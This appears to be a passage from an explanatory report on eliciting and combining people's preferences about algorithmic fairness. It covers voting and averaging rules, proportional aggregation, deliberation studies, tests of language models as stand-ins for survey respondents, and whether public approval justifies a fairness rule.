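Suppose five people rank ten recipients. Three put X first and Y second, and the other two put Y first and X last. The table shows what happens if the model of one person in the first group swaps X and Y by mistake.

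| | True rankings | After one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer X to Y | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Borda points for X | 27 | 26 |
| Borda points for Y | 42 | 43 |

One small mistake reverses the majority's choice but barely changes the Borda scores, because the Borda count takes into account how far apart a person ranks two options. Here the Borda count also favours Y, which nobody ranks below second.

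Kahng and colleagues prove that when two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors will reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. They also construct a case in which every majority-type rule is likely to reverse the order of two options despite clear margins.

The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent. If the food charity left out a feature that everyone cares about, all the models could be wrong in the same direction, and adding voters would not help. A rule can also reliably reproduce the result of a real vote and still be unfair to a minority.

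### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 60% of people care only about feature one and 40% only about feature two. Averaging their weights gives 0.6 for feature one and 0.4 for feature two. If option A leads by one point on feature one and option B leads by one point on feature two, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The majority wins every conflict like this in which the two leads are equal. The minority's preferred option wins only when its lead on feature two is more than 1.5 times the other option's lead on feature one.

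Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often this happens. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one and assume that two options are equally likely to differ in any direction. The groups then disagree about a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. The minority's share of those disputes is

(angle from the majority's arrow to the average arrow) / (angle between the two groups' arrows).

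In the example, the groups' arrows are 90° apart and the average is 34° from the majority's, so the minority wins 37% of disputes. Its share falls as the groups' views become more opposed:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by the 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 40% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |

Averaging the weights of two groups that want nearly opposite things mostly cancels them out. The average weight vector is shorter but still points roughly in the majority's direction, and only its direction affects the ranking. This cancellation matters less for the heart transplant study's averaged weights, because no respondent's weights could be negative, so no two respondents' vectors could be more than 90° apart.

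### Strategic answers

The minority can do even worse if people exaggerate. In the 60–40 example, the majority could pretend to dislike feature two by reporting weights of 0.75 and −0.67 instead of 1 and 0. Averaging these with the minority's honest answers gives feature one a positive weight and feature two a weight of zero, so the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't help itself by changing its answers, because it already gives feature two as much weight as the method allows.

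Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group could do better by changing only its own answers. According to Feffer's summary of the paper, a stable outcome exists only if the majority is large enough and the two groups' views are close enough.

This analysis assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences and that each group can react to the other's answers. Volunteers in an anonymous kidney survey have little reason to lie and don't know how others answered, but hospitals or patient groups helping to set a real policy might have a reason to lie and know how others answered.

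Some alternatives are harder to manipulate but have other drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight stops any one person from gaining by lying, though a group could still gain by coordinating its lies. But in the 60–40 example, the medians are the majority's weights, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another method picks one person at random and uses their weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 40% minority has a 40% chance of setting the rule, but people may not want a stranger to decide for them.

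### Sharing out a sequence of decisions

If researchers keep the individual models, they can share decisions between groups over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) considers people who approve one or more options in each round. If the most popular option always wins, a group of 51% who always agree can decide every round. The paper studies rules that would give a group of 20% about a fifth of the decisions.

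One of these rules builds on an idea the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén published in the 1890s. It works as if people saved money to buy decisions. Suppose six people always approve A and four always approve B. Each person earns $1 a day, and each decision costs $12. The six together buy a decision on day 2, the four on day 3, the six again on day 4, and both groups on day 6. Of the first five decisions, three go to A's supporters and two to B's.

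The rule also protects groups that agree only some of the time. If a share α of people all approve a common option in a share β of the rounds, then in about α × β of all rounds, at least one of them will approve the outcome. For instance, if 40% of people agree in half the rounds, at least one of them will approve the outcome in about 20% of all rounds. But a different member may approve each time, so every individual may approve far fewer outcomes than that.

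Two other rules ensure that at least one member approves that many decisions. The Method of Equal Shares does so only for groups that agree in every round, and it requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Proportional Approval Voting covers groups that agree less often, but it requires knowing every case in advance. A hospital can't know which patients will arrive next year, so only the savings rule would suit it without changes.

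Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained one model for each country and had the models vote on new dilemmas. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. When the countries didn't already agree, voting under the proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among them than the single model did. The test treated each country as one voter, so it doesn't show whether the rules would protect minorities within a country.

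These rules also count all decisions equally, so a minority could get its 40% in cases it hardly cares about and lose the ones that matter most to it. Because the outcome depends partly on which group has savings left, two identical patients could get different decisions in different weeks. Someone who values equal treatment might object to that more than to losing a vote.

### A fixed rule with a proportional guarantee

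Baharav and colleagues looked for a single set of weights that would treat every case by the same standard and still give minorities their share. They use the angular mean, which is the set of weights θ that minimizes

α₁ × angle(θ, θ₁)² + α₂ × angle(θ, θ₂)² + … + αₙ × angle(θ, θₙ)²,

where θ₁ to θₙ are the groups' weights and α₁ to αₙ are their shares of the population. The ordinary average minimizes squared straight-line distances instead. For the two groups that are 90° apart, the angular mean is 36° from the majority, so the minority wins 36/90, or exactly 40%, of disputes. It would also win 40% in every other row of the table above.

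With more than two groups, the guarantee covers all pairs of options, not just disputed ones. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180° from the weights of a group with share α. Two sets of weights order a share (180° − angle)/180° of pairs the same way, so the group agrees with the resulting order on at least a share α of pairs. The guarantee holds on average over many cases and, like Feffer and colleagues' analysis, assumes that options differ equally in every direction. In simulations without that assumption, the angular mean was still proportional.

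This is a modest guarantee for a small group. A group with 10% of the people is guaranteed agreement on only 10% of pairs, while a random ranking would agree with each person on about half the pairs on average.

The angular mean can also achieve proportionality in an odd way, by ranking options mainly on a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose 60% of people want as much as possible of feature one, 40% want as little as possible, and nobody cares about feature two. The angular mean gives feature one a weight of 0.31 and feature two a weight of 0.95 or −0.95. Since feature two is irrelevant to both groups, this works much like a lottery.

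Baharav and colleagues compared the angular mean with other methods using the weights of 19 people from the food charity, 404 from the five-session kidney study and 137 Moral Machine users. They counted each person as a separate group. People's weights were similar enough that all the methods gave nearly identical results on the full data. The person who agreed least with the rule still agreed with it on about 81% of pairs in the Moral Machine data and 58% in the food data, but on only 33% in the kidney data, which is less than with a random ranking.

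To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features in each dataset that divided people most. A value of 1 in this table means the person who agreed least got exactly their proportional share.

| Data | Average weights | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
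| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

Averaging failed the test in two of the three datasets, and the angular mean passed in all three. But with 404 people, one person's share is only about 0.25% of pairs, so a value of 3.3 means that someone agreed with the ranking on less than 1% of pairs. The Borda count did better than the angular mean in two datasets. In further tests with a few sharply separated groups, however, its value often fell to about 1 or below, while the angular mean's did not.

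Proportional Sequential Borda did best in every dataset. It fills the top place with the Borda winner, reduces the influence of the people who contributed most to that win, and repeats this for each place below. This guarantees each person their share, rounded down, within every batch of options. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee this. But without fixed weights, nobody can say in advance how much a year of waiting will count.

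Both kinds of guarantee also give every place in the ranking equal weight. But a hospital with one kidney gives it to the patient ranked first, so a minority gains nothing if the ranking matches its preferences only lower down.

### Finding something everyone accepts

People who get a proportional share of decisions may still find the overall result unacceptable. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) instead look for a lottery over policies that meets everyone's minimum standard. Their algorithm proposes lotteries and asks people only whether they would accept them. In one example, none of three policies is acceptable to all three people, but they all accept a lottery that chooses the policies with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

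The algorithm can also detect when no acceptable lottery exists, so an organization knows it needs better options. Requiring unanimity protects minorities completely, but it lets one person with a very high standard block every proposal.

### Negotiating instead of calculating

Discussion can change people's preferences or produce an option that wasn't on the list, whereas mathematical rules take preferences as given. *EARN Fairness* tested this with 18 participants who had no background in AI. Each first spent an hour using an interactive tool to explore fairness measures for a credit-rating algorithm and choose their favourites. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, more than any other measure. It compares groups' approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job. Nobody put demographic parity first.

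The researchers then formed three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences in different teams so that each team would have to negotiate. One person didn't attend. Each team had an hour to reach an agreement that every member approved.

- Team 1 used majority votes to shorten the list, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, members agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and check counterfactual fairness if someone complained.
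- In Team 2, members presented their choices in turn and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. They eventually combined conditional statistical parity with two measures of individual fairness.
- Team 3 held a debate in which a few people did most of the talking. The team adopted one member's argument that it should deal with bias against individuals first, so it put counterfactual fairness ahead of conditional statistical parity.

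The discussions sometimes improved people's understanding. They made one member of Team 1 realize how hard it would be to explain a measure that depends on similarity between applicants. But all three teams reached agreement by adding measures together, which can postpone a conflict instead of resolving it. The agreements left out how large a gap each measure should allow, and the participants had wanted very different limits, from 0% to 30% for gaps between groups. A lender applying a team's agreement might be unable to satisfy every measure at once.

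Negotiation also gives people unequal influence. An average counts a quiet person's preferences as much as a confident speaker's, while Team 3's result depended heavily on who argued well. Results from three small teams can't show how often this happens, or whether people directly affected by a decision would compromise as readily as volunteers discussing an imaginary lender.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

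Asking a language model what people would say can take less time than surveys or negotiations, but it may miss much of their disagreement. Dickerson and colleagues compared people's answers to kidney dilemmas with those of models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Across 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each of eight models the same questions 60 times, only 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers went against its own usual choice or the more popular option.

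Replacing a survey with a model would hide most of the disagreement that a fair way of combining preferences has to deal with.

The models made similar choices to people when nearly everyone agreed, but often differed from the majority on questions that divided people. Many models also put a patient's drinking habits ahead of age, whereas the 289 people they were compared with generally did the opposite. But two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer. People sometimes chose the older patient in that case.

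Training on people's answers improved the best of four smaller models from predicting 58% of choices to 77%, but a simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78%.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, found similar problems with a different task and some newer models. They used the answers of 150 people who each judged ten divisions of treasure among four pirates. Each person played one of the pirates and said whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for another. The models answered the same questions and matched the corresponding person's answer 55% to 67% of the time. More capable models did no better. The most recent, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched 61%, while the small model Phi-4 matched 67%.

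Most models were stricter than people. They nearly always accepted a division in which no pirate would prefer another's share, but were much less willing to accept the approximately fair divisions that people accepted about half the time. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Because participants were judging their own shares, these answers mix moral preferences with self-interest and are weaker evidence of how a model would judge a dispute between strangers.

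Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. One improved mainly by copying the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on questions about swapping. The researchers caution against using language models as direct substitutes for people's fairness judgements.

Virtual democracy would need a model of each person, which is even harder to build. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models didn't recover a person's preferences when shown examples of that person's earlier choices. In the heart transplant study, too, language models predicted people's answers no better than a weighted sum did.

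## Whether fairness rules should follow what people want

Suppose a lender surveys people carefully, combines their answers fairly and finds that most of them want equal approval rates. It still needs a reason to adopt that rule. The argument behind preference elicitation runs roughly like this:

1. Choosing a fairness rule is a value judgement.
2. The judgements of the public, or of the people the rule affects, bear on that choice.
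3. Elicitation can capture those judgements.
4. A rule that matches them is therefore more justified than one that doesn't.

Whether elicitation can capture people's judgements depends on the experimental evidence about elicitation, including how often people change their answers.

### Values and facts

Mathematics can show that two fairness measures conflict, but it can't show which one a lender should give up. This is the main reason for calling the choice a value judgement. Yet some fairness questions seem to have better and worse answers regardless of what people think. A court that gave black defendants longer sentences than white defendants for the same crimes would be unjust even if every citizen approved.

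Some popular answers also rest on factual mistakes. For example, someone may think that an algorithm can't discriminate by race if race isn't in its data. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders’ Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, point out that other details, such as postcode, can stand in for race.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people with no AI training write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating algorithm. Nine wanted to exclude certain features, and one asked why a lender would collect details such as gender at all. But a lender with no record of gender can't check whether it refuses women more often than men.

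These examples show that people can be wrong about fairness, but formulas and data alone can't settle which fairness rule to use. That choice also takes a value judgement, which can be better or worse than another. The postcode problem shows that ignoring race doesn't guarantee equal results, but someone could accept this and still think a lender should never consider race, whatever the results. Researchers can explain the problem to people before asking whether they care more about the information an algorithm uses or the results it produces.

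### Evidence or authority

People's judgements could matter in choosing a fairness rule for two reasons. They might be evidence of what is fair, because a large group may notice things that a few engineers miss. People might also have a right to a say in the rules they live under, even if they are no wiser than the engineers.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical version of the argument from evidence. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority's chance falls to about 16%. So when most people share a misconception, surveying more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

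The argument from authority requires people to understand the rule they are choosing, because their agreement gives it little authority if they have misunderstood it. It doesn't require them to be right, just as citizens don't have to pass an exam to vote.

### The public, experts or the people affected

The case for asking the general public is strongest when a public body makes the decisions, since everyone pays for that body and almost anyone could one day depend on it. But people who aren't directly affected by a decision may not know its consequences. Cheng and colleagues describe a proposal to reschedule school start times in Boston, which aimed to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. The proposal didn't account for the burden on families with children at different schools, especially lower-income parents with inflexible working hours. Those parents could have told the designers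 about this burden, which a survey of the whole city might have missed.

It isn't always clear who counts as affected, though. When a child welfare agency decides which reports of abuse to investigate, its decision affects the child, the parents and the staff, and a young child can't answer a survey. Cheng and colleagues interviewed four parents and eight social work students, some with experience as social workers, about an algorithm similar to one that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016. The two groups had similar patterns of answers, but the recruitment didn't ensure that the parents had ever faced an investigation.

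People with a stake in a decision may also put their own interests first. In a study by Luo and colleagues, thirteen participants tried to imagine the biases other people might face, while five drew on their own disadvantages, such as having been rejected before as an immigrant. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of the participants was waiting for the algorithm to decide on a real loan.

The people a rule affects can also suggest ideas that experts left off the list. Luo and colleagues' participants wrote 47 criteria, and only 15 used a single existing measure. Another eight combined existing measures, six were new measures of outcomes, and 18 concerned how the algorithm used information. One person wanted credit history to count for more than any other feature and age and gender to count for nothing, which a survey offering only group fairness measures could not have recorded.

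An open invitation won't reach everyone equally. Garg (2025), in *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews*, argues that people who already have advantages can more easily spare the time and handle the paperwork that taking part requires. Using records of behaviour instead of asking people doesn't solve this. According to *Whose?*, a chapter in Stanford's textbook on learning from human preferences, behaviour can differ from what people want because of tiredness, lack of time or cultural norms. A system that learns from behaviour may therefore serve some groups worse than others.

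### Whether people understand the measures

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave each of 349 people one of four fairness rules for hiring and tested whether they could apply it. The researchers asked, for example, whether the rule would always let a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. After they removed unreliable questions, the average score was 53%. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored roughly 40–50%.

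People had the most trouble with a rule about equal false negative rates. In hiring, a false negative is a qualified applicant who doesn't get an offer, and several participants couldn't see why an employer would turn down a qualified person. How well people thought they understood their rule was unrelated to their scores. People who understood their rule better tended to like it slightly less, so broad approval for a rule in a survey may partly reflect confusion.

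Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers with a dashboard that showed four fairness measures for a job-matching algorithm. Participants' median score on a test of understanding rose from 40% to 43% after they used the dashboard for about 17 minutes. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. People who were already familiar with fairness measures felt much more confident but scored only slightly higher, if at all.

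Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the algorithm treated worst. Their test scores didn't predict who would succeed, probably because the dashboard made the worst scores easy to find. People may therefore be able to report a problem even if they can't choose the right measure for fixing it. The low test scores also need some caution, because most of the marks depended on understanding how the dashboard combined the four measures into one score, and only 16% came from questions directly about what the measures meant.

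Luo and colleagues' participants did much better, averaging 89% on a test of fairness concepts. They had spent about 95 minutes with a researcher who explained each measure and answered questions. Their test was also multiple-choice, while most of Verheyden and colleagues' questions required written answers. The two scores aren't comparable, but they suggest that people can learn the basics with enough help. That help takes time, and the people Garg worries about may have the least time to spare.

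Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving more weight to people who show that they understand. But Saha and colleagues found that graduates scored about 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school, so this weighting would reduce the influence of people with less education. That is a serious problem if people have a right to a say in the rules they live under. Verheyden and colleagues also suggest using short quizzes to find misunderstandings and offer further explanation, which would help people understand without reducing their influence.

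Experts can make mistakes too. Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard divides a group's rate of job suggestions by the rate for the most favoured group, so a higher ratio means more equal treatment. Their paper later gives "a high ratio means the algorithm is fair" as an example of a misunderstanding, but that reading is correct by their own definition.

People can also understand a measure and still interpret the question differently. Cheng and colleagues asked whether three group rules were appropriate for each of five characteristics, such as race and age:

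| Rule | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Identify high-risk and low-risk cases equally accurately in every group | 67% |
| Label the same share of each group high-risk | 43% |
| Ignore the characteristic | 42% |

This ranking differs from the result on Mechanical Turk, where most people's answers matched demographic parity. But a "no" to equal shares could mean several things. One parent said no because a fair algorithm didn't need them, though similar shares would be ideal. Another said no because forcing the numbers to match would be manipulation. Someone else was happy to see similar shares but didn't mind if they differed a little.

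Support for equal accuracy was also weaker than it appears from the 67% figure. When the interviewers explained that equality might require making the algorithm less accurate for one group, participants generally objected. Before adopting a popular rule, an agency should therefore ask what people would give up for it.

### From approval to justification

Even a well-informed majority can approve of something wrong. The philosopher John Rawls argued that wanting something badly doesn't make it just, any more than believing something firmly makes it true. A survey can show that 80% of people favour a rule, but a lender needs a further moral principle to conclude that it should adopt the rule.

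One such principle is that people should be able to accept the rules that govern them. A rule that people accept after hearing the arguments therefore has an advantage over one that an engineer chose for convenience. If a lender asks nobody, its data scientists usually choose the rule, and their values have no special authority. People's considered judgements can help justify a rule, but they aren't enough on their own.

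*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that satisfying individual preferences can hold back social justice when resources are limited, using algorithms that assign students to schools as an example. If most parents avoid schools with many poor pupils, for instance, an algorithm that gives as many families as possible their first choice could deepen the segregation that makes those schools unpopular.

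### Prejudice and the law

A majority may also be prejudiced. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists anti-social preferences among the main problems with making AI follow what people want. If most residents of a town want a lender to turn away immigrants, a rule learned accurately from their preferences will discriminate, and averaging everyone's preferences may do little to protect the minority.

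Researchers could leave out hostile preferences, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed for spite and envy, but someone would then have to decide which preferences are hostile. The Stanford course slides treat overriding people's stated preferences as itself a fairness decision, because it determines whose preferences count. Removing hostile preferences also doesn't help people who have learned to expect too little. For example, applicants whom banks have refused for years may come to see a high refusal rate as normal.

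Anti-discrimination law sets limits that don't depend on a survey. American credit law, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. A common rule of thumb treats a group's approval rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate. The ten loan applicants show how this can conflict with what people want:

| Decisions | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's rate as a share of A's |
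|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's original decisions | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| A perfect forecast | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Equal approval rates | 60% | 60% | 100% |

If the public cared only about accuracy, a lender that followed its wishes perfectly would fall far below the 80% threshold. The lender might be able to defend its decisions, but not by citing public approval. If the public instead wanted equal approval rates, the lender might be tempted to set a lower cut-off for one race, which could break the ban on treating applicants differently because of race. Researchers should therefore check which rules are lawful before asking people to choose between them.

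The law sets a minimum and doesn't cover everything people care about. Thirteen participants in Luo and colleagues' study wanted to protect groups that the law doesn't, such as unskilled workers and people with more than two dependents. A lender could often add such protections legally. Laws can also be unjust, so a rule that follows them isn't necessarily fair.

### Consultation that changes nothing

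An organization can ask people what they want, ignore the answers and still claim their support. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied participation in AI design, partly by interviewing 12 researchers and practitioners, and warn that it is hard to tell how much real power a project gives the people it involves. Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard is a small example. Users could mark a relationship between two characteristics as unacceptable, but doing so changed nothing else in the dashboard.

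The choice of questions can also settle in advance the most important issue, which is whether to use an algorithm at all. Critics of child welfare algorithms, such as the writer Virginia Eubanks, argue that these tools subject poor families to disproportionate scrutiny because public agencies hold more data about them. A parent who agrees might not want the agency to use one. A survey about which error rates should be equal gives that parent no way to say so, and the agency could then present the parent's answers as support for a system the parent opposes.

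In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) question whether collecting people's structured preferences is enough to claim that they took part in a system's design. They set out ten dimensions for judging how non-technical people participate. At a minimum, an organization could say before a survey which decisions are still open and how it will use the answers, then publish what it changed.

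### Binding rule, advice or check

Elicited preferences can have three roles, which differ in what happens when people disagree with the organization making the decisions.

| Role | What happens when people disagree with the organization | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | The organization adopts the rule people prefer | People understand the options, and all the options are lawful and morally acceptable |
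| Advice | The organization can overrule people, but should explain why | People's judgements contain useful information |
| Check | The organization reconsiders a rule it chose for other reasons | Widespread objections often point to a real problem |

A binding rule gives people the most power and depends most on the four premises. It suits a case like the Pittsburgh food charity, where the voters knew the work and could reasonably disagree about how to balance distance against need. It is much less suitable for bail decisions, because the public might vote to take away a defendant's rights.

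Treating people's preferences as advice leaves responsibility with someone whom voters or courts can hold to account. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the team behind the Moral Machine, defends this advisory role. It compares crowdsourced preferences to opinion polls and public comment periods, and denies that the popular choice is always right. Officials may follow the advice only when it suits them, so they should have to give reasons for rejecting it.

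*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* proposes that a system should count as fair only if it passes formal tests and also seems fair to the people subject to its decisions. This could reveal problems that formulas miss, such as a lack of respect, poor explanations or no way to appeal. But if people always had to judge a system fair, a fair system could be rejected because they misunderstood it.

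An organization could avoid this by treating objections as a reason to investigate. If applicants object because they wrongly believe that a lender's algorithm uses gender, a better explanation may be enough. If they object because it penalizes people for having children, the lender may need to change the rule. Applicants usually see only their own result, so the lender would also have to publish its approval and error rates for each group before it could treat a lack of objections as agreement.
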